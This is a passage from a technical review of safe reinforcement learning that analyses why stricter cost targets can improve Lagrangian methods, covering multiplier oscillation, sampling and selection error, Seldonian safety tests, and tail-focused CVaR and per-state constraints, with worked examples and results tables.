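In this model, a larger η makes the cost swing less and the multiplier swing more. This helps reconcile two findings. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the benchmark paper, warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation. In the PID experiments, though, raising the rate shrank the cost swings until they disappeared. It also lowered return, apparently because the multiplier was jumping between its extremes.

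### What a margin buys

Researchers usually test the last policy that training produced, so the measured cost depends on when training stopped. Suppose cost swings as a sine wave of amplitude 10 around d'. It exceeds 25 for a share of training steps equal to

arccos((25 − d')/10)/π

for targets between 15 and 25.

| Training target d' | Mean cost over the cycle | Steps above 25 | Average excess over 25, all steps |
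|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 33% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 0% | 0 |

The first 5 units of margin remove a third of the violations and the next 5 remove the rest, because a sine wave spends most of its time near its peaks and troughs.

Published tables usually average several runs, which hides part of the effect. With a target of 20, a single run has a one-in-three chance of ending above the budget of 25. If five runs stop at independent points in their cycles, their average cost exceeds the budget only about 6 per cent of the time. However, the runs may oscillate together, because they start from similar policies with the same initial multiplier.

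The shadow-price inequality implies that a margin lowers the return by at least λ* per unit. In the factory example, where λ* was 1.20, a margin of 10 would lower it by at least 12 points.

Oscillation also lowers return, and a margin does not recover this loss. Because V* is concave in the budget, a learner that alternates between costs of 15 and 35 averages no more return than the best steady policy at 25. Lowering the target shifts the oscillation to lower costs on this curve but does not shrink it. Oscillation can therefore explain improved safety much more easily than higher return.

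A policy trained to a looser safety target could still have a low return if training stopped at a point in the cycle where the penalty had made it too cautious. SAC-Lagrangian's result on Ant fits this pattern, with low return and cost well under budget. But that result is an average over five seeds, and five independent runs would all end in the lower half of the cycle only once in 32 times.

### What the theory guarantees

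Theorists have used deliberate tightening to remove violations that the Lagrangian method would otherwise leave. The basic reason it works takes one line. Every update raises λ by at least η(J_C − d'), even when the floor at zero intervenes. Summing over T updates from λ = 0 gives

average J_C during training ≤ d' + λ_T/(ηT)

With λ_T = 2, η = 0.01 and 1,000 updates, the last term is 0.2. The average cost during training can then exceed the target by at most 0.2, so setting the target 0.2 below the budget keeps the average within budget.

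Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, extend the idea to a learner that must also estimate how its environment works. In episode k, they subtract from the limit a margin ε_k that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Over K episodes, estimation errors and the leftover multiplier each contribute violations that grow roughly as √K. The sum of the margins grows at the same rate, and the researchers set the margins large enough to cancel both sources of violation. Total violation then stays below a constant however long training lasts, while the total shortfall in return still grows roughly as √K.

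They also give an upper bound on the return lost to the margin. If some policy has a cost c⁰ below the budget d, a margin ε loses at most the fraction ε/(d − c⁰) of the maximum possible return. With a budget of 25, a margin of 5 and a known zero-cost policy, the loss is at most one fifth, because following the zero-cost policy in one episode out of five and the optimal policy in the others lowers the mean cost from 25 to 20.

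The margins in the theorem are far too large to use in practice. For a tiny problem with five states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a maximum episode cost of 10, the formula keeps the margin above 5 for about 80 million episodes, even with a 5 per cent allowance for failure. The theorem shows that a vanishing margin can work, but it gives little guidance on whether to train at 20 or at 15.

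*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) tightens the limit by a small amount κ and proves that the resulting policy has zero violation of the original limit and comes within ε of the best return. The number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. The best earlier method with zero violation needed 1/ε⁵ samples, so halving the error took 32 times the data. The proof assumes a simulator that the learner can query from any state.

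Neither result covers the policy that an experimenter would normally keep. The algorithm of Bai and colleagues outputs the average of all its iterates, meaning the successive solutions that training passes through. Liu and colleagues' primal-dual bound applies to a running total in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. (Their zero-violation guarantee does hold in every episode, but it belongs to a different algorithm, which uses linear programming and needs a known safe policy to start from.)

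Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain why the distinction matters in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Suppose training alternates between policies with costs of 15 and 35. With a limit of 25, the excesses are −10 and +10, so the total violation is zero even though every second policy is unsafe. A mixture that picks one of the saved policies at random before each episode meets the limit on average, but the last policy may not. Müller and colleagues stress that better proofs would not close this gap, because the iterates oscillate even though their average converges.

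They therefore count only the positive excesses, which cannot cancel, and change the algorithm to keep that total under control. The policy receives a small bonus for randomness, and the multiplier update becomes

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)

with λ kept between zero and a maximum. The factor 1 − ητ makes old violations fade out of the sum. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the last iterate converges when the learner can evaluate policies exactly. When it has to learn the environment as it goes, total positive violation still grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

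The fading also makes cost settle slightly above the limit, because the multiplier comes to rest where J_C − d = τλ. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 2, the overshoot is 0.2. Müller and colleagues deal with this by choosing a small τ, but making the training target stricter by a margin of 0.2 would also cancel it.

### Damping the swing instead

If the multiplier reacts too late, the obvious remedy is to make it react sooner. PID control, a standard technique in engineering, adds two terms to the running sum:

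λ = max(0, K_P·(J_C − d) + K_I·(sum of past excesses) + K_D·(latest rise in cost))

Suppose the past excesses sum to 100 and K_I is 0.01, so the sum alone gives a multiplier of 1. With K_P = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.5 when cost is 35 and 0.5 when cost is 15. The multiplier falls as soon as cost falls, so the K_P term acts as the friction missing from the spring model.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the K_P and K_D terms both helped without a lower target. The K_P term reduced total violation during training on four Safety Gym tasks, across a wide range of multiplier learning rates. On one of the harder tasks, it also gave combinations of high return and low violation that the plain method never reached at any learning rate. The K_D term removed the initial overshoot.

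In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that PID depends heavily on well-chosen settings. Their alternative, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates how noise and policy changes are affecting the cost and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. It also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving one that starts at the policy's current cost and descends smoothly to d, so an unsafe policy has a target looser than d early in training.

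The table shows their results on CarPush, a task in which a small car pushes an object. Each cell gives the share of training spent in violation, then the average cost.

| Base algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% / 43.4 | 62% / 33.7 | 42% / 29.2 |
| TRPO | 55% / 31.0 | 45% / 25.8 | 29% / 20.5 |
| DDPG | 66% / 35.0 | 52% / 28.4 | 47% / 21.6 |
| TD3 | 81% / 43.4 | 70% / 38.9 | 41% / 20.7 |

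A cost that followed a steady sine wave around the limit would exceed it half of the time. With the plain multiplier, the cost exceeded the limit more often than that in every row, and in all four comparisons on a second task with a racing car. Many of the violations must have come from cost that fell late or stayed too high, rather than from regular oscillation. A lower target might help with that too, by making the multiplier grow faster at the start.

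In ADRC's experiments, however, starting with a loose limit and tightening it during training was safer than imposing the final limit from the start. On the racing task with PPO, the full method spent 33 per cent of training in violation, compared with 65 per cent without the moving limit. Tightening the limit faster also tended to increase violations, which reached 63 per cent at the fastest setting.

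Zhang and colleagues also tested finished policies on the Swimmer task. With TRPO, the violation rate was 38 per cent under PID and 12 per cent under ADRC. Mean cost fell only slightly, from 21.3 to 19.0, so the drop in violations fits the oscillation account. Return rose from 28.7 to 36.3. With PPO, ADRC halved the violation rate and barely changed return, but mean cost fell by a quarter, from 22.4 to 16.8, which may explain the drop in violations. Both results resemble the benefit that people report from strict targets, but ADRC's final target was no stricter than PID's.

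*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* addresses a harder case, where a neural network assigns a separate multiplier to every state, so an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states. Its method adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts immediately while the multiplier catches up, and trains the network towards a calculated value instead of nudging it. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, this method gave the best overall balance of return and cost. PID and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method, built on the same base algorithm, only partly reduced the fluctuations and often lost return. The new method also imposes a tight limit in every state, so its success comes from both damping and strictness.

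In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add a correction that applies only while the policy is over the limit, so it leaves the solution of the original problem unchanged. The correction is weaker where cost responds sharply to changes in the policy, since a large step there would overshoot. They report faster recovery from violations and higher returns within the limit than with other multiplier and penalty methods.

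Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start correcting the policy before its cost reaches the limit. Their method, IP3O, uses a fixed penalty factor P instead of a multiplier, and the penalty depends on x, the expected cost minus the limit. Above the limit, the penalty is P·x. Below it, the penalty becomes a small bonus, P·w(exp(x/w) − 1), which levels off as the policy gets safer. The setting w controls how far below the limit the incentive reaches.

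This amounts to a small built-in margin. The best policy lies where the slope of the curve, P·exp(x/w), equals the return gained from one more unit of cost, which is roughly λ*. That puts x at −w·ln(P/λ*). With w = 0.5 and P twenty times λ*, cost settles 1.5 units below the limit. (Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that their problem and the original share a solution once P is at least λ*. It seems to overlook this shift, which appears whenever P is larger.)

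IP3O earned good returns while staying within the limit of 25 on the running tasks, and it had the fewest violations there and in a second set of environments. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, w = 0.5 worked best. Reducing it to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations, and going above 0.5 added little safety. A wider margin therefore helped up to a point, even though IP3O has no multiplier to oscillate. Hazra and colleagues blame the abrupt change in the penalty at the limit, which can make learning unstable even when the penalty weight is fixed.

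### Does damping remove the benefit of strictness?

If oscillation is the cause, a stricter target should help a plain multiplier much more than a well-damped one. A clean test would train one algorithm four times, at targets of 25 and 15, each with and without damping. None of these papers reports that experiment, but one comes close.

*Saute RL* compares three multiplier methods on Safety Gym's Car Goal task, using costs recorded during training. Mean cost was 16.7 with the plain multiplier, 13.7 with PID and 1.0 with a CVaR limit. Task scores were 2.91, 2.91 and 2.72 respectively, with standard deviations of about half a point. The reduction in mean cost with PID damping was therefore less than a fifth of the reduction with the CVaR limit. The highest-cost 1 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 83 under PID and at least 64 under the plain multiplier, so damping did not reduce the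 extremes.

On its face, this counts against oscillation as the main cause. But the evidence is weakened because PID did not differ significantly from the plain multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. There may have been little oscillation to remove, or PID may have failed to remove it. If PID failed, the comparison does not rule out the oscillation explanation. The Ant results point the same way as the Car Goal results, though, since SAC-PID had low cost on Ant without the higher return of the CVaR methods.

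Strictness may also make the oscillations worse. In the spring model, a lower target widens the gap between the starting cost and the target, and usually raises λ* as well, so the oscillations are larger. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated sum grows rapidly when the limit is very tight and the initial policy is unsafe. To address this, it replaces the sum with a weighted average that favours recent excesses.

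The multiplier also comes down more slowly under a strict target. Cost cannot fall below zero, so no update can lower λ by more than η·d'. Suppose an untrained policy has a cost of 60 for ten updates, with η = 0.01. At a target of 25, the multiplier reaches 3.5 and needs at least 14 updates to return to zero. At a target of 10, it reaches 5 and needs at least 50. At a target of zero, it never comes down. The policy may therefore spend much of its training under far too heavy a penalty, which would make it safe but unproductive.

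Tail-focused targets give the multiplier a larger and noisier signal. For the 90/10 policy described earlier, the mean cost is 10, which is 15 below a limit of 25, while the CVaR is 100, which is 75 above it. The CVaR is also estimated from ten episodes instead of a hundred, so its random error would be about three times as large even if costs varied no more in the tail than elsewhere. Both effects make the multiplier swing more sharply, and in the PID experiments sharp swings accompanied the loss of return.

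Keswani and colleagues' sweep over α offers some reassurance, because cost crossed the threshold more often with the ordinary mean than with tail limits. But a run with a lower average cost can cross the threshold less often even if its cost swings more widely. Separating the two effects would require measuring the size of the swings around each run's own average.

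## Second explanation: costs measured in training understate costs at test time

Even a steady multiplier controls only the measured cost, an average over a limited number of episodes. If that average is lower than the policy's true mean cost, the policy can meet its target in training and still exceed the budget in the test. A stricter target leaves room for this error. Measured cost can be too low because episodes vary by chance, because a search selects policies whose costs were underestimated, or because test conditions differ from training conditions.

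### Sampling noise

Suppose the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40 and the algorithm averages 100 episodes. The standard error of the average is then 40/√100 = 4. If the budget is 25, the average is exactly 25, and nothing else is known about the policy, there is about a 50% chance that its true mean cost is over budget.

A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors only 5 per cent of the time. To reduce the chance of being over budget to 5 per cent, the measured cost therefore has to be that far below the budget:

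d' = 25 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 18.4

The margin shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many.

| Episodes averaged | Standard error | Target for a 5% chance of being over budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 18.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 22.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 24.3 |

Rare, severe episodes make small samples less reliable than the table suggests. The 90/10 policy described earlier incurs a cost in one episode out of ten, so it has a 35 per cent chance of incurring none in a sample of ten. The measured cost and its spread would then both be zero, and nothing in the sample would indicate the risk.

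Sampling noise alone does not make measured costs too low on average, because it raises them as often as it lowers them. The multiplier adds up measured excesses over many updates, and independent errors mostly cancel in the sum. Noise can explain why one finished policy is over budget, but it can't easily explain why the average across a set of seeds is over budget, which would require errors that tend in the same direction.

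### Why selection makes the odds worse than even

A search for high return that relies on noisy cost measurements tends to select policies whose costs were underestimated. Suppose the budget is 25, and five policies with true mean costs of 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30 each earn more than any policy within the budget. A researcher measures every policy over 100 episodes and keeps the one with the highest return among those measured at 25 or less. The policy at 26 has a 40 per cent chance of passing and the policy at 30 has an 11 per cent chance. If the errors are independent, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the five passes and the search selects a policy that is over budget. A target of 18.4 would reduce that chance to about 6 per cent.

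The odds are worse than even because unsafe policies tend to earn more reward, so one whose cost is underestimated beats the safe policies. Overestimating a safe policy's cost only removes that policy from the running. Having more candidates also raises the chance that an unsafe one's cost is underestimated. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a check wrongly accepts any given unsafe solution with probability δ, a search over |Θ| solutions can return an unsafe one with probability as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}. With δ at 5 per cent, this worst-case probability reaches 1 at 20 solutions. A neural network has far more possible parameter settings than that, but similar policies measured on the same episodes share most of their errors, so the real risk should be much lower than the worst case.

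How exposed training is to selection bias depends on the algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian runs new episodes for every update, so the bias arises mainly when a researcher picks a checkpoint or seed by its logged cost. SAC-Lagrangian instead relies on a network's cost predictions, so its policy can drift towards actions whose cost the network underestimates, until new episodes correct the predictions.

### When the test differs from training

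Keswani and colleagues switched off exploration noise before testing their policies, which could raise or lower costs. Without the noise, a running robot might go faster and break its speed limit more often, while a navigating robot might steer more accurately and hit fewer hazards.

If the test adds 3 to the mean cost, the target in the example has to fall from 18.4 to 15.4. Extra training episodes would shrink the 6.6 that covers sampling noise but not the 3, because they only make the estimate of the mean training cost more precise.

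### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, called Seldonian, that addresses the selection problem. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour and a tolerance δ, and the algorithm must keep its probability of returning an unacceptable solution to at most δ.

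To see how this works with a cost budget of 25, suppose there are 500 recorded episodes. By reweighting them, the algorithm can estimate the cost of policies other than the one that produced them. Suppose each episode gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 40 for any candidate, and δ is 5 per cent. The steps are then:

1. Split the data. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues use 20 per cent for choosing a candidate and 80 per cent for testing it, which here means 100 and 400 episodes.
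2. Choose the candidate with the highest estimated return on the first part, subject to an inflated bound on cost. The margin is twice the one that the later test will use. With 400 test episodes the standard error is 2, so the doubled margin is about 6.6 and the candidate's measured cost must be at most 18.4.
3. Test that candidate on the second part with the single margin of about 3.3. Its measured cost must be at most 21.7.
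4. Return the candidate if it passes. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the user can keep an existing policy.

The candidate stage uses a stricter limit than the test. A candidate with a true cost of 21.7 would pass the test only half the time, while one with a true cost of 18.4 would pass about 95 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to language models, justifies the stricter limit by the multiple comparisons problem, in which repeated evaluation on the same data leads to overconfidence that a candidate will pass.

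The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test. Since the search never uses the second part of the data, the guarantee doesn't depend on how many candidates the search considered, and the factor |Θ| disappears. The stricter limit in step 2 makes the algorithm more likely to return a policy at all. If a researcher responded to a failure by trying new candidates on the same test data, selection would bias the test again.

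Step 3 uses Student's t-test, which treats the average cost as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call such versions quasi-Seldonian because the assumption is reasonable but not exactly true. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it and holds for any costs within a known range, but it needs a much larger margin:

margin = b √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here b is the range of possible costs. In the running tasks, an episode's cost can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, so with 400 episodes and δ at 5 per cent, the margin is 61, which is more than the whole budget.

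In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues simulated a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before meals, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial policy. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. But the standard algorithm had no separate safety constraint or safety test, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra margin contributed.

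Testing on separate data leaves the search fewer episodes to learn from, and the best split is unknown. *Safety Test*, a tutorial from the same research group at UMass, puts 40 per cent of the data into candidate selection and calls the choice arbitrary. *SNPL* (2025) argues that splitting often makes the choice of policy unstable or leaves too little statistical power, and it offers guarantees that use the whole dataset. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which deals with prediction systems that may abstain, still uses splitting. It constructs candidate rules on one part of the data, selects among them on another and certifies the result on a third.

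### A margin for errors in a learned model

Some algorithms learn a simulator of their environment and use it to plan. Costs in the simulator can be wrong, and planning seeks out exactly the places where an error makes a rewarding action look safe. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a margin to every predicted cost:

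predicted cost + κ · u(s, a)

The term u(s, a) measures how uncertain the simulator is about action a in situation s, and κ sets the size of the margin. The limit stays the same, but actions the system has rarely tried use up more of it.

For problems with finitely many situations and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough margin makes any policy that satisfies the inflated constraint safe in the real environment. Their formula for the uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the system has tried a given action in a given situation, but it is too cautious to use directly. In their test problem, a grid with 64 squares and four actions, the formula gives about 8.9/√n at δ = 5 per cent. The quantity it bounds never exceeds 1, so the formula is uninformative until n reaches about 80. The whole experiment collected 15,000 samples, an average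 of about 59 for each combination of square and action.

In practice they therefore treat κ as adjustable. They compared fixed values with a version that updates κ after each real episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_C − d))

This looks like the multiplier update, but it changes the safety margin instead of the penalty weight (α here is a step size). The margin grows when the cost of real episodes is above the limit and shrinks when it is below.

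They tested the method on HalfCheetah, where a speed-based cost was limited to 152, and on a car-racing game in which the car should never skid. Each cell below gives the return, then the cost, then the number of training episodes that exceeded the limit. Training lasted 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 in the racing game.

| Margin size κ | HalfCheetah (limit 152) | Car racing (limit 0) |
|---|---|---|
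| 0 | 1588 / 198.1 / 80 | 26.9 / 9.3 / 184 |
| 0.1 | 1774 / 179.9 / 70 | 35.4 / 2.3 / 149 |
| 1 | 1093 / 111.5 / 0 | 6.2 / 0.4 / 30 |
| 10 | −37 / 5.4 / 0 | 1.0 / 0.4 / 52 |
| Adaptive | 1456 / 144.3 / 1.7 | 21.7 / 0.4 / 93 |

HalfCheetah broke the limit in most episodes with no margin or a small one, and it never learned to run with κ = 10. With κ = 1 it was safe, but it left more than a quarter of the limit unused, and its return was a quarter lower than the adaptive version's. In the racing game, κ = 10 led to more violations and a lower return than κ = 1.

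Raising κ from 0 to 0.1 increased the return and lowered the cost on both tasks, a surprising pattern that strict targets sometimes produce. But all four policies still exceeded their limits. The gain in return may also be noise, because the paper's table gives no spread for these figures.

In the grid experiment, a margin helped while the simulator was poor, but a fixed margin became a drawback as more data improved the simulator. Averaged over 100 simulated grids, training without a margin ended within the cost limit and close to the best possible return, but about ten of the 30 intermediate policies broke the limit. A fixed κ of 0.1 cut the violations to 0.7 but lowered the final return from 0.50 to 0.45. The adaptive margin had no violations and a return of 0.49.

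### Larger perturbation radii in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers between 2018 and 2021 provides an older parallel. Small pixel changes can make a neural network misclassify an image. The perturbation radius is the most that any pixel may change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified training aims for a network whose answer provably stays correct under every change within the radius. Verified error is the share of test images for which a checker cannot prove this. A network that stays correct on an image at a radius of 0.2 also does so at 0.1, just as meeting a strict cost limit also means meeting a looser one.

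Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, calculate the lowest and highest value each unit in a network could take, layer by layer, and train on the resulting worst case. They write that training at radii above the test radius creates robust models that "generalize better". On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a training radius of 0.2 for the network they report at a test radius of 0.1. Its verified error was 2.23 per cent, against 3.01 per cent for an earlier method by Wong and colleagues trained at 0.1. Error on unaltered images was almost the same, at 1.06 and 1.08 per cent.

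The two networks differ in method as well as radius, so this is not a controlled comparison. Gowal and colleagues trained at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and in their graphs they highlight whichever did best at each test radius. At a test radius of 0.1, three of the four training radii were larger than the test radius, so choosing the best result slightly favours a larger training radius.

Later work kept the practice on MNIST. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reached a verified error of 7.02 per cent at a test radius of 0.3. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) followed that paper in training at 0.4 for a test radius of 0.3, and at 0.2 for a test radius of 0.1, "to mitigate overfitting". Its verified errors were 6.90 per cent at 0.3 and 2.05 per cent at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the 2021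 paper compared training at 1.1 times the test radius with training at the test radius itself. The larger radius improved results little, so the researchers dropped it.

The contrast between the datasets fits the idea that a margin covers the gap between training and test performance. On CIFAR-10, the best verified errors were around 66 per cent at a radius of 8/255. A network with that error rate on test images probably fails on many training images too, and a margin does not fix those failures. But the margin on CIFAR-10 was also only a tenth of the test radius, while the margins on MNIST were either a third of the test radius or equal to it, so the size of the margin could explain the contrast instead.

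### What measurement error predicts

If sampling noise and selection are the cause, the best training target should move towards the budget as data grow. Thomas and colleagues describe this pattern in their regression algorithms, which limit the difference between average prediction errors for two groups of people. With plenty of data, the solutions end up just inside the limit. A margin that covers a change in conditions should stay even with more data. If oscillation is the cause, the best target should not shift in this way, because oscillation can occur even when the algorithm knows the exact cost. Training at 25 and at 18.4 with 10, 100 and 1,000 episodes per cost estimate would help separate the two explanations.

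The measurement-error explanation also predicts that stricter targets help test results more than training results. A run with a target of 25 should appear to meet it in the training log and exceed it only on new episodes. Keswani and colleagues' sweep over α does not fit this well, because cost often exceeded the threshold during training when the limit was on the ordinary mean.

Some failures are also too large for sampling noise to explain. Tetteh and Fleming's SAC-Lagrangian policies had a mean cost of 308 on HalfCheetah after training with a target of 25. Costs between 0 and 1,000 have a standard deviation of at most 500, so the standard error of an average over 100 episodes is at most 50, well below the gap of 283. Either a difference between training and test conditions or a failure to learn could produce a gap that large. The costs logged late in training would distinguish the two,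 because they would be near 25 if the conditions differed and near 308 if the policies had failed to learn.

Measurement error is a weak explanation for higher returns. On Ant, Keswani and colleagues' SAC-Lagrangian policies had a low return even though they left much of the cost budget unused. Overestimating the cost in training might have made the policies too cautious, but a stricter target would then have made them even more cautious.

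## Third explanation: tail-focused targets change the learning signal and the landscape

Oscillation and measurement error can explain why a stricter target lowers cost, but neither does much to explain why return would rise. A third explanation is that a tail-focused target keeps correcting a policy that already meets the mean-cost limit, and focuses those corrections on the worst cases. It may also move the policy out of a mediocre solution where training against the mean would have left it. The evidence for better-aimed corrections is fairly good, but the escape from mediocre solutions is still largely conjecture.

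### Corrections that stop too soon

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates cancellation with a language model that answers two prompts. In its setting, costs can be negative, and a response is safe if its cost is at most zero. One response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5, so the mean is −2.5 and the model meets a mean-cost limit of zero. The multiplier λ therefore falls, and once it reaches zero, training optimizes only helpfulness, even though the second response is still unsafe.

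They fix this by replacing each cost C with the rectified cost, max(C, 0), before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and λ rises. Rectified costs cannot offset each other because none is negative, so their average reaches zero only when practically every response is within the limit. Peng and colleagues prove that a penalty on this average is equivalent to the per-case constraint if λ can grow as large as necessary. For a robot with a budget of 25, the rectified cost is max(C − 25, 0). The 90/10 policy described earlier has a mean cost of 10, so it satisfies the mean constraint and isn't corrected, but its rectified cost averages 7.5.

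Rectification also changes which cases the training corrects. With an ordinary mean and a positive λ, lowering the −10 response to −15 is worth as much as lowering the 5 to 0. If the first change is easier, the model may become more cautious where it was already safe. With rectified costs, only the second change counts. The training algorithm follows the same logic: it splits each batch, trains the safe responses on helpfulness alone and penalizes cost only in the unsafe ones. This is probably the best reason to expect strictness to cost little return, since the policy gives up reward only in the cases that need it. (In one of their experiments, per-case training kept reducing unsafe responses in a model whose safety the mean constraint no longer improved.)

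Something similar happens across the situations a robot encounters. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) limited dangerous actions to 10 per cent of steps in two Safety Gym tasks. During training on the button task, they plotted the predicted cost from each state in a batch. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard mean-cost method, the costs formed a roughly symmetric hump centred on the limit, so the average was about right but about half the states exceeded it. This would be true of any symmetric distribution with its mean at the limit, but the plot is a useful reminder of how many unsafe cases an acceptable average can contain.

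Their own method requires the expected cost from every starting state to stay within the limit, wherever some policy can achieve that. A second neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state, so the penalty can be heavy beside a moving obstacle and zero on open ground. Of 100 test episodes on the button task, 3 were dangerous, compared with 52 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 66 for PPO-Lagrangian. On a car navigation task the counts were 8, 69 and 47 respectively. The method's return was lower than both baselines' on both tasks, and on the car task it was 40 per cent below TRPO-Lagrangian's and 32 per cent below PPO-Lagrangian's. But on three running tasks with a speed limit, it had the highest return of the four methods tested and kept the average speed within the limit. The Safety-Gymnasium results split between running and navigation in much the same way. The comparison doesn't isolate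 the effect of strictness, because the base algorithm also differs: the new method builds on soft actor-critic, and the methods it was compared with build on TRPO and PPO.

One theorem in the same paper shows that, under convexity assumptions, the best return with a limit on every state is at least as high as the best return with a limit on the mean. Another shows that, if every starting state can be made safe, all policies that meet the state-by-state limit also meet the mean limit. The stricter problem then cannot have a higher optimum, so both theorems can hold only if the two optima are equal. Ma, Guan and colleagues concede that the convexity assumptions "may be a little strong".

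*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting the expected future cost in every state that the policy can reach, because a dangerous state that the policy seldom visits adds little to the average cost. In practice, the algorithm reduces the weight on reward wherever a network predicts high risk, and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. Collisions fell by a third on an Ant task with moving obstacles, and violations fell by at least half in a driving simulator, without a significant loss of task return. These gains come from combining the algorithm with another safety technique, which trains a second policy to steer away from danger.

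Cancellation explains why a policy that stops improving at the limit has a bad tail. But that policy still passes an evaluation that measures only mean cost, so this doesn't yet explain why stricter targets help. The corrections can explain a higher return only if they also lead training to a better policy.

### A larger and differently aimed correction

Suppose eight of ten recent episodes have a cost of 10 and the other two have a cost of 70, so the mean is 22. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, the usual update lowers λ by 0.03. The CVaR of the worst fifth is 70, so an update based on CVaR raises λ by 0.45. Even a mean-cost target of zero would raise it by 0.22.

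The theorem by Keswani and colleagues that CVaR never gives the weaker signal comes with an exact formula for the difference. If k of the N episodes are in the tail, then

CVaR − mean = (1 − k/N) × (CVaR − average of the other episodes)

In the example this is 0.8 × (70 − 10) = 48. The difference is zero only if all the costs are identical. Above the limit, λ therefore rises faster under CVaR, and below the limit it falls more slowly. The theorem covers a single update for a given set of episodes, so it doesn't establish that training ends with a better policy. A larger step size would also enlarge an upward correction, but it cannot turn a decrease into an increase, as CVaR does here.

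The choice of measure also affects the policy's updates. Lowering one of the 70s to 60 reduces the mean by 1, as does lowering one of the 10s to zero, but only the first change reduces the CVaR, by 5. A penalty on CVaR therefore favours fixing the bad episodes over adding caution to the ordinary ones.

SL-SAC penalizes the policy for the tail of future costs that a network predicts from each situation, but it sets λ from the tail of recorded costs in recent episodes. Keswani and colleagues separated the two because a network that underestimates the tail early in training would otherwise keep the penalty too low. They identify this as a weakness of WCSAC, which takes both from the network.

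If focusing on the tail helps, a tail-focused target should produce higher return than a lower mean-cost target that results in the same mean cost. Comparing a CVaR limit with a mean-cost target of 25 doesn't test this, because both the focus on the tail and the overall strictness change. This explanation also doesn't apply when the stricter target is itself a mean. PPO-Lagrangian achieved its high return on Hopper after training with a mean-cost target of 5, which lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones just as a target of 25 does.

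### Local optima at the edge of the limit

The landscape argument applies to any strict target. Training improves a neural network policy through small updates, so it can end at a local optimum, a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. A cost limit may create more local optima, where every small change either lowers the return or breaks the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) warn in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that a policy that reaches the limit too early, or oscillates near it, can end in a local optimum that is safe but earns little reward.

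In an invented example of how a stricter target could help, a robot can either take a shortcut past some hazards or learn a detour around them.

| Policy | Mean cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Short cut, driven fast enough to use the whole budget | 25 | 110 |
| Short cut, driven as carefully as possible | 12 | 84 |
| Detour, half learned | 8 | 60 |
| Detour, fully learned | 5 | 130 |

On the short cut, each extra unit of cost brings 2 units of return. With a target of 25, λ therefore settles near 2 and the robot stays on the short cut with a return of 110. With a target of 10, even the most careful version of the short cut exceeds the target by 2 units, so λ rises by 0.02 at each update. Switching to the half-learned detour loses 24 units of return and saves 4 units of cost, so the switch becomes worthwhile once λ passes 6, about 200 updates later. From there, small improvements lead the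 robot to the full detour. The cost is now under the target and λ falls, but the robot stays on the detour because any small change would lower its return.

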